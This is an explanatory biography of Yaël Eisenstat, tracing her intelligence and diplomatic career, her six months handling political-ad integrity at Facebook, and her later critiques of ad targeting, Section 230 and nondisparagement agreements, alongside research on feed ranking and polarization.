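# Yaël Eisenstat: from CIA officer and diplomat to critic of technology companies

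## Government service, ExxonMobil and first public writing

Yaël Eisenstat is an American technology policy specialist who spent 13 years in US intelligence and diplomacy before she began working on social media's effects on democracy. She worked for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the State Department and Vice President Joe Biden, and then for the oil company ExxonMobil. In 2018 Facebook hired her to lead its elections integrity work for political advertising, which aimed to stop people from using the service to mislead voters, suppress votes or interfere in elections. She left after about six months and has since argued that online platforms should be held accountable for the harm their design and business decisions cause. Her 2020 TED talk on the subject has more than two million views, according to her website. Since November 2026 she has run NGO-ISAC, through which US nonprofits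 share warnings about digital attacks.

| Dates | Organization | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | CIA | Analyst on Africa |
| 2004–2006 | State Department, Nairobi | Foreign Service officer |
| 2006–2009 | National Counterterrorism Center | Senior intelligence officer |
| From 2009 | Office of Vice President Biden | Special adviser, counterterrorism and Africa |
| About 18 months, before 2013 | Joint Terrorism Task Force, New York | Analyst on loan to the FBI |
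| 2013–2015 | ExxonMobil | Corporate social responsibility strategist |
| From 2016 | Kilele Global | Founder |
| 2017–2018 | New York University (NYU), Center for Global Affairs | Adjunct professor |
| June–November 2018 | Facebook | Global head of elections integrity operations, political advertising |
| 2019–2020 | Cornell Tech | Visiting fellow |
| About 2020–2022 | Betalab, Berggruen Institute, Institute for Security and Technology | Research, fellowship and advisory posts |
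| Autumn 2022–January 2024 | Anti-Defamation League | Vice president, Center for Technology and Society |
| January 2024–2026 | Cybersafety Research Center, NYU | Senior fellow, later director of policy and impact |
| From November 4, 2026 | NGO-ISAC | Chief executive |

### Thirteen years in government

Most of what the public knows about Eisenstat's government work comes from her own accounts, not personnel records. She gave the two fullest in *Trump and the Intelligence Community*, a 2017 interview with the Carnegie Council (a New York ethics institute), and the *Young Professionals Briefing*, a 2023 Council on Foreign Relations panel for people in their twenties. These accounts and most press descriptions of her career agree on the main points.

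Eisenstat earned a bachelor's degree in international relations at the University of California, Davis, and a master's in international affairs at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies, where she concentrated on Africa. She expected to become a diplomat or an aid official. She told the Council on Foreign Relations that when she finished in 1999, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development had both frozen hiring, and she applied to the CIA "in a panicked moment." A man at the agency spent her interview talking with her about Africa, and the CIA offered her a job the next morning. She started in 2000 as an analyst, turning raw intelligence into written assessments for policymakers.

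On September 11, 2001, Eisenstat was on a training trip to Strategic Command in Omaha, where President Bush's plane landed that day. She has said she knew at once that her career had changed. Many of her colleagues went into counterterrorism, but she calls her own path counter-extremism, which meant spending time on the ground with the people most open to extremist messages and trying to "get to people before they're sucked in." Her work was therefore concerned with persuasion from early on, and she later looked at Facebook with that in mind.

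In 2004 she moved to the State Department as a Foreign Service officer and served as a diplomat in Nairobi until 2006. The National Counterterrorism Center, which pools terrorism intelligence from across the government, then asked her to help build up its Africa program. As a senior intelligence officer there, she coordinated the counterterrorism part of the President's Daily Brief, the classified summary prepared for the president. Much of that job was getting agencies with different standards to agree on a judgment. She told the Carnegie Council that the FBI writes with a possible prosecution in mind, while the CIA gives its best reasoned assessment of foreign intelligence. In 2017 she drew on this experience to explain why it was "a pretty big deal" that several agencies had reached a high-confidence finding on Russian interference in the 2016 election.

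In 2009, Biden's office was looking for a global counterterrorism adviser, and Antony Blinken interviewed Eisenstat. By her account, the conversation turned to what the United States should do in Sudan, and she ended up with both the counterterrorism and Africa portfolios.

Sources differ on her title. *Former CIA Analyst*, Bennett's 2017 report for the Daily Caller News Foundation, calls her Biden's former national security adviser, as do some biographies. But the Carnegie Council and the Council on Foreign Relations introduced her as a special adviser, and she describes herself on her website only as "White House advisor." Blinken, who interviewed her, was the vice president's national security adviser from 2009 to 2013. Special adviser is therefore the title to use. The other title probably began as a loose way of saying she advised Biden on national security.

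After working at the White House, she spent about a year and a half in New York on loan to the FBI. She worked on Somalia cases with the Joint Terrorism Task Force, in which federal agents and local police investigate together. She left government in 2013.

Sources disagree on how many of those years she spent at the CIA. The Guardian has credited her with 13, and other biographies say nearly a decade. Thirteen years is the length of her whole government career, including two years as a diplomat. HuffPost, which interviewed her in January 2017, reported more cautiously that she spent more than half of a 13-year career at the CIA. Her first four years are less than half of 13, so HuffPost's figure must include some of her later postings to other offices, when the CIA presumably remained her employer. Counting those postings makes "nearly a decade" possible, but a total of 13 would also have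 to include her time as a diplomat.

### ExxonMobil and Kilele Global

From 2013 to 2015 Eisenstat worked at ExxonMobil's headquarters in Irving, Texas, on what she called the company's "corporate social responsibility efforts and strategies." She told the Carnegie Council that her group used research to persuade the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, to spend "$80 million, or something like that" on programs for women's economic empowerment around the world. She credited the colleagues who worked on the program.

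She told the story in March 2017, when Tillerson had just become Donald Trump's secretary of state, to explain why she wanted to give Tillerson a chance. She thought he was not an ideologue and would listen to a well-argued case, though she already doubted that he would have much influence in the administration. Her view of him was fairly generous, given that she had attacked the president in print two months earlier.

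She founded Kilele Global, a political risk firm, in 2016. Such firms advise clients on how politics and security may affect their business in a given country. ThinkND's *Yaël Eisenstat*, a short biography from the University of Notre Dame, lists her as "head of a global risk firm," and her website still directs press inquiries to a Kilele address, but neither describes the firm's clients or work. Eisenstat skipped over this period when she spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, and said it was complicated to leave the intelligence world and work out who she was as a private citizen.

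### From extremism abroad to division at home

Eisenstat says her focus changed in about 2015. In *These Disinformation Trends Worry Expert Yaël Eisenstat* (2024), an interview with the free-expression group PEN America, she said she had studied how information campaigns radicalize people since before social media was part of the discussion. Recruiters in the "analog world" had to win people over in person. She came to think that as more of life moved online, the same tactics became easier to use on a large scale and no longer needed human contact.

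She defines radicalization broadly, to include both people whose increasingly extreme views lead them to act in anti-democratic ways and people who refuse to treat anyone with the opposite view as worth engaging with, or even having in their lives. Including the second group lets her extend her argument from terrorism to ordinary American politics. Readers who think radicalization should mean a readiness for violence will see much less continuity between the two halves of her career than she does.

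Eisenstat first made the argument in full in "American Hate Is a Bigger Threat Than Foreign Terrorism," published in Time in June 2016, days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. She wrote that she feared the "implosion of our country at the hands of our own citizens" more than economic collapse or defeat by terrorists. As evidence, she wrote that as an official she had drunk tea with anti-Western clerics and talked with accused terrorists without raising her voice, yet she shuddered at the thought of discussing abortion or guns with Americans who disagreed with her.

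She attributed the difference to choice. Many people abroad are born into communities where they meet few other views, so a conversation may teach both sides something. Americans have every chance to explore but, she argued, have "intentionally self-segregated," and people who cling to their opinions despite that freedom are much harder to talk to. She applied the point to national politics, arguing that voters and members of Congress who would rather see the country fail than give a president they hate a single victory bring about the end of American power themselves.

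As a remedy, she imagined a National Reconciliation Task Force that would send people to host discussions in American towns, borrowing from the "hearts and minds" campaigns that the United States runs in war zones. She dropped the idea within a few lines because too many people distrusted the government and would not take part. She turned instead to private citizens, suggesting conversations at dinner tables and in discussion groups, films and television that showed people with opposing politics getting along, and universities that encouraged all viewpoints instead of creating "safe spaces." She excluded neo-Nazis and anyone else who advocated violence.

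The article is a candid account of one person's reactions, and it spreads blame fairly evenly. It does little to support its headline, since it never compares the damage done by domestic hatred with the damage done by terrorism. Its comparison between foreign and American conversations also has a weak point, which Eisenstat partly concedes. At home she was a neighbor with a stake in the outcome, but she met those clerics and suspects as a representative of the US government, and people may well be civil to an official with power over them for reasons that have little to do with open-mindedness.

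Her later description of the article does not match it. At the Council on Foreign Relations, she dated it to 2015 and summarized it as a former counterterrorism official saying that social media "is radicalizing us all." But the article refers to the Orlando shooting and the 2016 election, so it cannot be from 2015. Social media is also a minor part of it. She wrote in one sentence that such services make it easier for people to choose their circles by politics, religion or race, "or to even have these circles selected for us," and in another that the technology industry could play a "pivotal role" in healing the country. She may well have been worrying about platforms by 2015, but the article she published in 2016 was about citizens, Congress and cable news, and in it she saw technology companies partly as a source of help.

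### The speech at CIA headquarters

Few readers of the Time article would have known that Eisenstat had worked for the CIA, because she did not discuss it in public. She began to do so after Trump visited the agency on January 21, 2017, the day after his inauguration. He spoke for about 15 minutes in front of the memorial wall, where 117 stars represented CIA officers who had died in the line of duty, and spent much of that time attacking the news media over their coverage of the inauguration. Eisenstat told HuffPost that one of the stars was for a friend who died in Ethiopia in 2003.

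In her first on-the-record comment, she pointed out to HuffPost that CIA staff do not sit until the president tells them to. Trump had boasted of long standing ovations, but he never told the staff to sit, so all 400 stood throughout. Her article, "The Shocking Affront of Donald Trump's C.I.A. Stunt," appeared in The New York Times the next day. She said she wrote it in about an hour, partly in rage.

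Eisenstat objected partly to Trump's use of the memorial wall, which he had mentioned once, calling it "very, very special," before he turned to himself. *Former CIA employees blast Trump's speech in front of memorial wall*, from SOFREP, a news site run by military veterans, quotes her charge that he used a symbol of "the ultimate sacrifice as a backdrop for his vanity." Her broader objection concerned the agency's neutrality, which it needs in order to tell presidents things they don't want to hear. Trump had told the audience that almost everybody in the room had probably voted for him, though he would not ask for a show of hands. Eisenstat thought the remark could have come from a "dictator's handbook." Bennett quotes her as writing that Republicans and Democrats serve side by side at the CIA and that "political ideology had no place in our work."

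Other CIA veterans were nearly as angry. A former case officer who writes for SOFREP said it was the crassest political speech he had experienced, though not the first given there. Another former officer gave Trump some credit for turning up and saying that he supported the agency. One of Eisenstat's first mentors, upset by her comments to HuffPost, wrote to her that some of the staff had come because Trump was the president and they wanted to hear him. She said she understood, and that all the other former colleagues who responded had thanked her.

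In the Carnegie Council interview that March, she said that a president is free to read an assessment and then do something else, and that analysts have no business objecting. She saw danger in a president who says the analysis has no value, because he will then have nobody to rely on when a real crisis comes. She expected morale to suffer and worried about officers collecting intelligence in countries that the president had offended, though she said she did not know of evidence that anyone's job had yet become more dangerous. Students had already begun to ask her whether they should still apply.

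### The 2025 clearance revocation

On August 19, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's director of national intelligence, announced that she had revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials, including Eisenstat, who had left government 12 years earlier. In her memo, Gabbard accused the 37 of "politicization or weaponization of intelligence" for personal or partisan ends, failure to protect classified information, failure to meet professional standards of analysis, and other unspecified "detrimental" conduct. Koch (2025) reports in *Gabbard removes clearances from 37 officials at Trump's direction over politicizing intelligence* that the order took effect at once, ended all access to classified material and called for any government contracts or employment to be terminated. Gabbard said that Trump had directed her to revoke the clearances.

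The memo gave no evidence for its accusations, the Associated Press (AP) noted in a report that the Marshall Independent ran as *Trump admin. revokes security clearances of 37 current and former gov't officials*. The memo also did not say which accusation applied to whom. *Trump admin revokes security clearance for 37 intelligence professionals*, from the Jewish news agency JNS, names Eisenstat and adds that the government gave no specific reason for including any individual.

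Reporters found a partial pattern among the 37. More than two dozen had signed a 2019 letter supporting the House's impeachment proceedings against Trump, according to Miller, Nakashima and Strobel, in *Continuing purge, Gabbard revokes security clearances of 37 current, former officials*. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist close to Trump, had circulated the letter three weeks before the revocations and urged the government to strip the signers of their clearances. Others on the list had worked on the assessment of Russian interference in 2016, or for Presidents Obama and Biden. None of these reports lists Eisenstat as a signer. She had worked in the Obama White House and had criticized Trump in print since 2017. Both facts would fit the pattern, but no official has given either as the reason.

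Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected the same day in *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chairman On Director Gabbard's Abuse and Politicization* (2025), calling the list "seemingly random" and the decision "a reckless abuse of the security clearance process." He and Republican Senator Susan Collins had introduced a bill in June to bar the executive branch from revoking clearances over political views or as retaliation. Mark Zaid, a lawyer for intelligence officers who was suing over the loss of his own clearance, told Axios (*Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 U.S. officials*) that publishing the names may have broken the Privacy Act, which restricts releasing such records without the person's consent.

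The practical effect on Eisenstat is uncertain. Nobody outside the government knew how many of the 37 still held a clearance, according to AP's *A look at those Trump has targeted* (2025). One of them, the Latin America specialist Mark Feierstein, told Miller and colleagues that he had not had one since 2021. None of the reports quotes a response from Eisenstat, and it is unclear whether the government has since changed its decision. Her website's current biography does not mention the revocation.

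## Six months at Facebook in 2018

Facebook hired Eisenstat while it was expanding its election work in response to Russian interference in the 2016 US campaign. In September 2017 the company said it believed that people in Russia had bought about 3,000 politically divisive ads in the months before and after the vote. That month its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to more than double the team working on election integrity, according to Fortune (2017). In October the company said it would hire 1,000 more people to review ads, Reuters (2017) reported. According to Facebook's timeline of its own measures, *Elections Investments and Improvements* (2020), in May 2018 the company began requiring political advertisers in the United States to confirm their location and put a "Paid for by" label on their ads, and opened its Ad Library, a public archive that keeps political ads for seven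 years.

By then, Eisenstat had been speaking at technology conferences about the breakdown of civil discourse. She described her hiring in *A Former Facebook Insider*, a 2019 podcast interview with Slate's Lizzie O'Leary. On an earlier podcast, she had been asked whether Zuckerberg was to blame. She said he probably never set out to destroy democracy, but she doubted he included people with her background in his decision-making. She told her interviewers at Facebook, "Don't hire me if you don't mean it." Facebook called with its final offer in April 2018, one minute after Zuckerberg finished a day of testimony to Congress. The job was to build and run a new team as head of Global Elections Integrity Operations.

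Eisenstat's job was narrower than its title suggested, covering only political ads. She worked in the "business integrity" part of the company, which dealt with advertising, while other people handled elections for the policy staff and the news feed. She said she had interviewed for a different position and had not clearly understood from the recruiter that this one was limited to political ads. News reports overstate her role when they call her Facebook's former head of elections integrity without mentioning advertising.

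### From the second day to November

She started in June 2018 and spent her first day in orientation. On her second day, she first met her new boss, by video call, and he or she told her that her title would be manager. Eisenstat told O'Leary that nobody could blame this on her performance, since she had not yet done any work. In her 2020 TED talk, *Dear Facebook, this is how you're breaking democracy*, she said the company also changed her job description and cut her out of decision-making meetings.

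One of her two best-known ideas from the following months began as a question. Facebook already sent some ordinary posts to outside fact-checkers, and she asked an internal discussion group why it did not do the same with ads, which many users could not tell apart from posts. Engineers and project managers replied with suggestions, while senior people stayed silent. "I didn't actually say we should or we shouldn't," she told O'Leary, and she was unsure whether she wanted Facebook to judge what was true. She sounded firmer two years later, in NPR's *Ex-Facebook employee says company has known about disinformation problem for years* (2021), where she listed fact-checking among the ideas that had led to her losing the job.

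The other was a detailed plan, which she described in a 2020 Brookings article, *How to combat online voter suppression*. Facebook was under pressure from a civil rights audit and preparing for the November midterm elections, but by her account it was not checking ads for false information about voting. Her team worked with several offices on a proposal to scan political ads for false claims about voting procedures. Opponents wanted more data on how common such ads were and asked whether a solution would work worldwide. She answered that even one such ad, which Facebook would have been paid to run, could do serious damage. After what she called a "fierce debate," the company rejected the plan.

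Facebook was tightening its rules on voter suppression at the same time. In October 2018 the policy manager Jessica Leinwand (2018) announced a ban on false claims about how to vote and whether a vote would count, adding to an existing ban on false dates, places and eligibility rules. Users could report incorrect voting information, and state election officials got their own reporting channels. Eisenstat's plan went further by having Facebook look for false claims in ads before anyone complained. According to Facebook's timeline, the company did not ban paid ads that called voting useless or told people not to vote until June 2019, about seven months after she left. That suggests her concern was reasonable, though nothing on record connects the ban to her proposal.

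She also traveled to India with Facebook's research team in 2018. She told PBS NewsHour in October 2021 that people there showed the team evidence of troll farms, fake engagement and the spread of hatred, and begged the company to act. The researchers returned with recommendations.

Eisenstat left in November, after what she has called "just shy of six months." Accounts of her departure vary. In the Brookings article, she wrote that she left after the argument over voter suppression convinced her she would never have the power to do her job. Her website also says she left, and the Berggruen Institute's biography of her says she did so because she realized she could not change the company from within. But she told NPR, "I was pushed out for these kinds of ideas." Both versions could be true if she resigned after her managers had taken away much of her role. None of these accounts specifies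 whether she resigned or Facebook dismissed her.

### How a targeted political ad worked

Most of her later criticism concerns the tools that Facebook sold to campaigns. Suppose, for example, that a candidate for governor has the email addresses of 50,000 supporters. Her campaign uploads them to Facebook, which matches 30,000 of them to users' accounts. The campaign can then show ads to those users, who are called a "custom audience."

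The campaign then asks for a "lookalike audience." Facebook works out what the 30,000 have in common and finds, say, 300,000 other people in the state who resemble them. None of these people gave the campaign an email address, and the campaign pays to show them ads without learning their names.

Next the campaign divides the audience. Young people in the state capital see an ad that promises to close the plant within two years. People in the town around the plant see one that promises to protect every job there. The campaign also uploads a list of people likely to vote for her opponent and tells them to expect four-hour lines at their polling places. Within each group, Facebook's software shows the ad mostly to the people it predicts will respond. A neighbor outside these groups may see no ad.

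Candidates could always tell two towns different things, but Eisenstat worried that Facebook made it inexpensive to do so precisely, with little chance that the other town or a reporter would notice. She told O'Leary it was "really terrifying" that a company could show two billion people two billion versions of the truth.

### The Washington Post article and the Ad Library

Eisenstat made this case in The Washington Post on November 4, 2019, under the headline "I worked on political ads at Facebook. They profit by manipulating us." Facebook had just confirmed that it would let politicians run false ads. She wrote that the "real problem" was that Facebook "profits partly by amplifying lies and selling dangerous targeting tools," according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook's political ads policy comes under more scrutiny* (2019). She also wrote that people above her at Facebook had accused her of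 "creating confusion," Business Insider reported.

She proposed that Facebook suspend political ads until it could be more open about targeting, but she did not want it to ban them permanently, as Twitter had just decided to do. When Facebook asked her about a ban in her job interview, she had said it would help incumbents, who already have access to the press, at the expense of small parties and challengers. Zuckerberg also opposed a ban, partly for the same reason.

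Her Brookings article the next year described what she wanted the public to know. In the invented case, Facebook would disclose whether the campaign had used an uploaded list or a lookalike audience, whether the company's algorithms had amplified the ad, and whether the name after "Paid for by" belonged to a verified advertiser. In January 2020 the Ad Library showed how much an ad had cost, how often people had seen it, and their age, gender and location, according to the Southeast Missourian. A reporter could have found the ad about four-hour lines in the library, but not learned that it was aimed at a list of the opponent's voters.

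Potoroaca's *A former Facebook executive says the company can't stay out of politics* summarized her point that verifying advertisers could lend their ads false credibility. Outside findings also supported her concern about the label. While she was still at the company, The New York Times found a loophole that let some ad buyers disguise themselves, and Facebook promised to fix it (Fortune, 2018). On the eve of the midterms, Fortune reported that the researcher Jonathan Albright had collected 5,000 political ads over three months. He found influential pages run from abroad that had advertised for up to four months without a "Paid for by" disclosure.

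Zuckerberg was reportedly open to limits on microtargeting, the practice of aiming ads at very narrow groups, but in January 2020 Facebook kept its targeting tools and made smaller changes that gave users more control. Fortune (2020) reported that users could choose to see fewer political ads and limit how advertisers reached them through uploaded lists. Rob Leathern (2020), in *Expanded Transparency and More Controls for Political Ads*, wrote for the company that the Ad Library already made advertisers more accountable because anyone could see the ads politicians were running.

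Meta has since met part of her demand. In 2022 it began publishing a summary of how each political advertiser's page targets its ads, including its use of custom and lookalike audiences and the share of spending on each. The summary groups a page's ads together, so a reader still cannot tell which list was used to target the ad about the lines, or how Meta's software chose who saw it. In October 2025 Meta stopped selling political, electoral and social issue ads in the European Union, where a new law requires disclosure of how such ads are targeted. Meta called the law's requirements unworkable. It continued to sell political ads in the United States.

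### Immunity, politics and scale

Eisenstat says three considerations guided Facebook's major decisions: keeping its legal immunity under Section 230, not angering people in power, and accepting only solutions that scale.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If the invented candidate's ad defamed her opponent, he could sue her campaign but generally not Facebook. Eisenstat accepts the basic principle. She told O'Leary that if she built a website on Squarespace and put illegal material on it, she should be responsible and Squarespace should not. But she objects that Facebook, unlike a web host, also chooses what to amplify and to whom, and she later developed this objection into proposals to change the law.

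Fear of losing immunity is a weak legal reason to avoid checking ads. Section 230 also protects services that remove material in good faith, so Facebook could have rejected a false ad without losing its protection for everything else. It would have been responsible only for words it wrote itself, such as a correction. The company also had a political reason to be careful, because Congress can change the law, and in 2020 Trump threatened Twitter's immunity after Twitter put a fact-checking label on his tweets.

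Her claim about people in power has some support. She told Nawaz and colleagues that when she raised fact-checking in 2018, senior leaders had already decided not to fact-check the president, to protect their standing with the party in office, and that she had not known this at the time. The Associated Press' *As Trump Impeachment Inquiry Launches, Facebook Says It Won't Fact Check Politicians* (2019) reports that Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, said in September 2019 that politicians had been exempt from its fact-checking program for more than a year. The exemption therefore existed while she worked there, but Clegg's statement does not confirm the motive, which she inferred later.

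She has also claimed that Facebook's policy office in Washington had a say when far-right groups appealed over their ads. The claim rests on her word, though reporting by the journalist Benjamin Wofford makes it more plausible. In *One Man's Outsized Influence on Facebook*, an interview with Tech Policy Press, he described the quiet influence of Joel Kaplan, a senior policy executive. One of his main examples is Facebook's handling of a 2020 post by Trump that included the words "when the looting starts, the shooting starts." That case involved a president's post rather than a far-right group's ad, and it came two years after her time at Facebook.

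The dispute over voter suppression is her best example of the demand for scale. She argued that every election has its own rules and local conditions, so waiting for one worldwide solution meant never acting. Facebook did face a real difficulty. Leinwand wrote that the company could not verify every claim about conditions at polling places around the world, and that it sent doubtful cases to fact-checkers. But during Eisenstat's last months there, Facebook introduced the special channels for US state election officials. These were a local solution, so the company was evidently willing to make some exceptions, at least for American elections.

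### Facebook's defense and the leaked documents

Facebook defended its 2019 policy on grounds of free expression. In *Facebook, Elections and Political Speech* (2019), Clegg argued that few things are scrutinized as much as what politicians say in established democracies with a free press. DW's *Facebook exempts politicians' posts from fact-checking* (2019) quoted him as saying it was not Facebook's role to "referee political debates." Zuckerberg said that people should be able to see what politicians say, true or not, according to Fortune (2019).

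This argument is a serious one for speeches and public posts, and Eisenstat partly agreed with it, since she did not want Facebook to be the arbiter of truth either. It is weaker for targeted ads. Clegg relied on journalists and opponents to catch a politician's lies, but they can only do that if they know what voters are being told. The Ad Library helped, though in 2019 it left out most of the targeting information they would need.

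In October 2021, thousands of internal documents leaked by a former employee gave Eisenstat's broader criticism its strongest support. In one internal report, staff had concluded that Facebook "helped incite the Capitol Insurrection" of January 6, 2021, and the documents showed that the company had failed to stop the growth of groups that promoted false claims of a stolen election. According to Nawaz's summary, they also showed that leaders had ignored employees' warnings. Eisenstat told NPR that the decision not to fact-check politicians, combined with software that recommended extreme groups to users, had made a "perfect storm."

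Facebook rejected responsibility for the riot. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the company had labeled candidates' posts with the latest vote counts, paused new political ads and removed the original "Stop the Steal" group in November 2020. After the riot it removed posts containing that phrase and suspended Trump. Eisenstat replied that such measures could not make up for years of inaction. Her criticism is fairly strong where it concerns the groups, but the documents do not show how much of the violence Facebook caused.

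Many of the documents date from 2019 and 2020, after she had left, so they support her account of the company's practices better than her account of her own job. She told PBS they proved that Facebook had treated India's ruling party leniently for political reasons, and showed that 87 percent of its spending on classifying misinformation went to the United States, which had about 10 percent of its users. But she described the 2018 trip, and what the research team recommended after it, from memory.

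Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook fired, described the company's treatment of warnings similarly. She told Fortune (2021) that whether anyone acted on a problem seemed to depend entirely on "how much I yelled." Zhang worked on political manipulation in other countries entirely in her spare time. Her account does not cover the dispute over Eisenstat's plan.

Facebook has not publicly given its own account of Eisenstat's employment in any of this coverage. It did not immediately respond to Business Insider in 2019. Its 2021 reply to NPR, as the network reported it, addressed its election measures and its rules for politicians but not her job. Meta had not responded to NPR (2022) about her allegations when the network recorded another program with her. Eisenstat is therefore the only source for her demotion on the second day, her exclusion from meetings and her reasons for leaving.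 Her account of the demotion has changed little since 2019. The lack of confirmation from former colleagues is not strong evidence against her, because technology companies often use nondisparagement agreements to stop former employees from criticizing them. She attacked this practice in a later Washington Post article.

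## Fellowships and proposals for platform regulation

Eisenstat was free to criticize Facebook because she had turned down its severance package. She explained her refusal in *Facebook Silences the People Who Know Its Operations Best* (2021), a Washington Post article on nondisparagement agreements. The package would have required her to promise never to say anything negative about the company, its products, its staff or the terms of her employment, while Facebook would have made no such promise about her.

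The article also gives her plainest account of how she left Facebook. She asked to move to a part of the company where she would have the power to do her job, and then, she said, "I was fired." This matches what she told NPR but conflicts with the versions in which she left by choice. It is probably accurate, since it is more specific and less flattering than the alternatives. Facebook declined to comment to the Post.

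Eisenstat argues that companies once used non-disparagement agreements to settle disputes but now include them in routine exit paperwork. Confidentiality agreements already protect trade secrets, so a ban on disparagement only stops criticism. Employees often have to decide quickly, just as they lose their income, and the public and regulators don't hear from the people who know most. A company could answer that nobody has to sign and that it pays those who do. Eisenstat's refusal shows that people can decline, but only if they can afford to give up the money.

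Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, did sign. She published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in 2025, and Meta obtained an emergency arbitration order that stopped her from promoting it. According to *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (Ortutay, 2026), she sued in June 2026 to lift the order, and she says in her complaint that Meta wants $50,000 for each violation. Meta replied that she had accepted a large payment and that the book was full of false claims and had already been found in breach by an arbitrator.

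The law has moved only partly toward Eisenstat's position. In 2021 California passed the Silenced No More Act, a bill she had written about, but it protects people who disclose unlawful conduct at work, such as discrimination, not those who criticize a company's ad policies. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that employers generally may not offer severance agreements that forbid disparaging statements, KQED reported. But federal labor law excludes supervisors, so the ruling might not have covered someone who ran a team.

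### Posts from 2019 to 2022

Over the next few years Eisenstat held several short research and advisory posts. She was a visiting fellow at Cornell Tech's Digital Life Initiative in New York from 2019 to 2020. Her website lists an item on Section 230 from that period, and a joint publication by Cornell Tech and a University of North Carolina center on how platforms could protect the 2020 vote. From April to November 2019 she also advised the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against products designed to capture attention. Those dates come from InfluenceWatch, a site critical of her views, which took them from her LinkedIn page.

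She was then researcher in residence at Betalab, which ThinkND describes as an early-stage investment program for start-ups interested in "Fixing The Internet." One of its companies, Rownd, built tools that let people withdraw consent for a business to hold their data, according to Betaworks' *Building a Better Internet*. None of these sources describes her research there.

Eisenstat was a fellow at the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, from April 2021 to March 2022. Her role was to help convene round tables on how the digital public square had changed and to recommend what to do about it. Her best-known work from that year is an essay in the institute's magazine, Noema. From October 2021 to September 2022 she was also senior adviser for technology and democracy at the Institute for Security and Technology. None of the selected publications on her website are attributed to that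 post.

### The argument of the TED talk

Eisenstat reached her largest audience with her 2020 TED talk, which is transcribed on Amara, a subtitling site. She argued that Facebook earns money by keeping people's attention, so it judges success by engagement and user growth, and its software ranks posts by how well they hold attention. Inflammatory material does that best, she said, because "lies are more engaging online than truth" and a business built on speed gives nobody a reason to stop and think. She argued that as people see more of this material, along with posts that confirm what they already believe, they grow more hostile and lose the ability to compromise.

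She compared this with terrorist recruitment and cited a Wall Street Journal report on a 2018 internal Facebook presentation, according to which the company's algorithms helped extremist groups grow and polarized users. She said that anger and mistrust had long existed in America but that the platforms had "dramatically tipped the scales."

### Evidence on ranking and polarization

Researchers have since tested parts of this argument. The claim that ranking promotes inflammatory content holds up fairly well on Twitter. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared what about 800 users saw in Twitter's ranked feed in early 2023 with what they would have seen in chronological order. Among political tweets, 62 percent of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed. Users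 said the political tweets chosen by the algorithm made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer those tweets to the ones in the chronological feed.

The evidence for the last step, from ranking to polarization, is weaker. Meta and outside academics ran the largest tests on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) randomly switched some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the services. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, as Eisenstat would predict, but more content from untrustworthy sources on both services, which she would not predict. Their political attitudes, including how much they disliked the other party, did not measurably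 change.

*Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) describes an experiment with another 23,000 users. Cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of them did not change their attitudes either.

These experiments have serious limits. Three months is a short time to undo years of use, and participants' friends, newspapers and politicians stayed the same. An experiment on individuals cannot detect whether ranking changed how politicians and publishers behave, which would affect people on every kind of feed. Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so its normal algorithm may have been worse than the one tested. Average results also reveal little about the small number of people a platform pushes toward extremism, who are Eisenstat's greatest concern.

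*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) describes two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, that did not need the company's help. A browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign, moving posts that expressed partisan hatred or antidemocratic attitudes up or down. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The researchers equated that shift with roughly three years of change nationwide, but how long it lasts is unknown.

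*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) reports an experiment that assigned almost 5,000 American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several issues, including the criminal investigations of Trump. Moving the other way had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following activists they had found through the algorithm. That may help explain why Meta's users did not change when researchers turned ranking off. Even on X, the feed made no significant difference to how people felt about the opposing party.

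Ranking can promote hostile posts, and hostile posts can make people somewhat more hostile. But nobody has shown in a field experiment that replacing a platform's whole ranking system with a chronological feed reduces polarization. In 2020, Eisenstat wrongly spoke as if the matter were settled.

### Hosting a post and amplifying it

Eisenstat wants Congress to update, not repeal, Section 230, the law that shields platforms from most liability for users' posts. In 2020 she took part in the SXSW session *Section 230 Debated*, and that September the NYU report *Regulating Social Media* (Barrett, 2020) thanked her, among others, for her insights. In her TED talk she said companies should answer for how their recommendation engines spread a post, how their algorithms steer people toward it, and how advertisers use their tools to target people with it.

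Suppose a man falsely claims on Facebook that a named election worker threw away ballots, and sixty of his friends see the post. In Eisenstat's view, he alone is responsible, because Facebook has only hosted it. Then Facebook's software detects a burst of angry comments and shows the post to two million strangers, some of whom send the worker death threats. The company chose to spread the post for profit, and Eisenstat would let the law hold it responsible for that choice. Today, Section 230 would defeat the worker's defamation claim against Facebook in most courts.

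The Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act, which House Democrats introduced in 2021, made a similar distinction. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Tech Regulation Through Transparency*, it would have removed a platform's immunity when it knowingly or recklessly recommended content that materially contributed to physical or severe emotional injury. The election worker's case might well have met that test.

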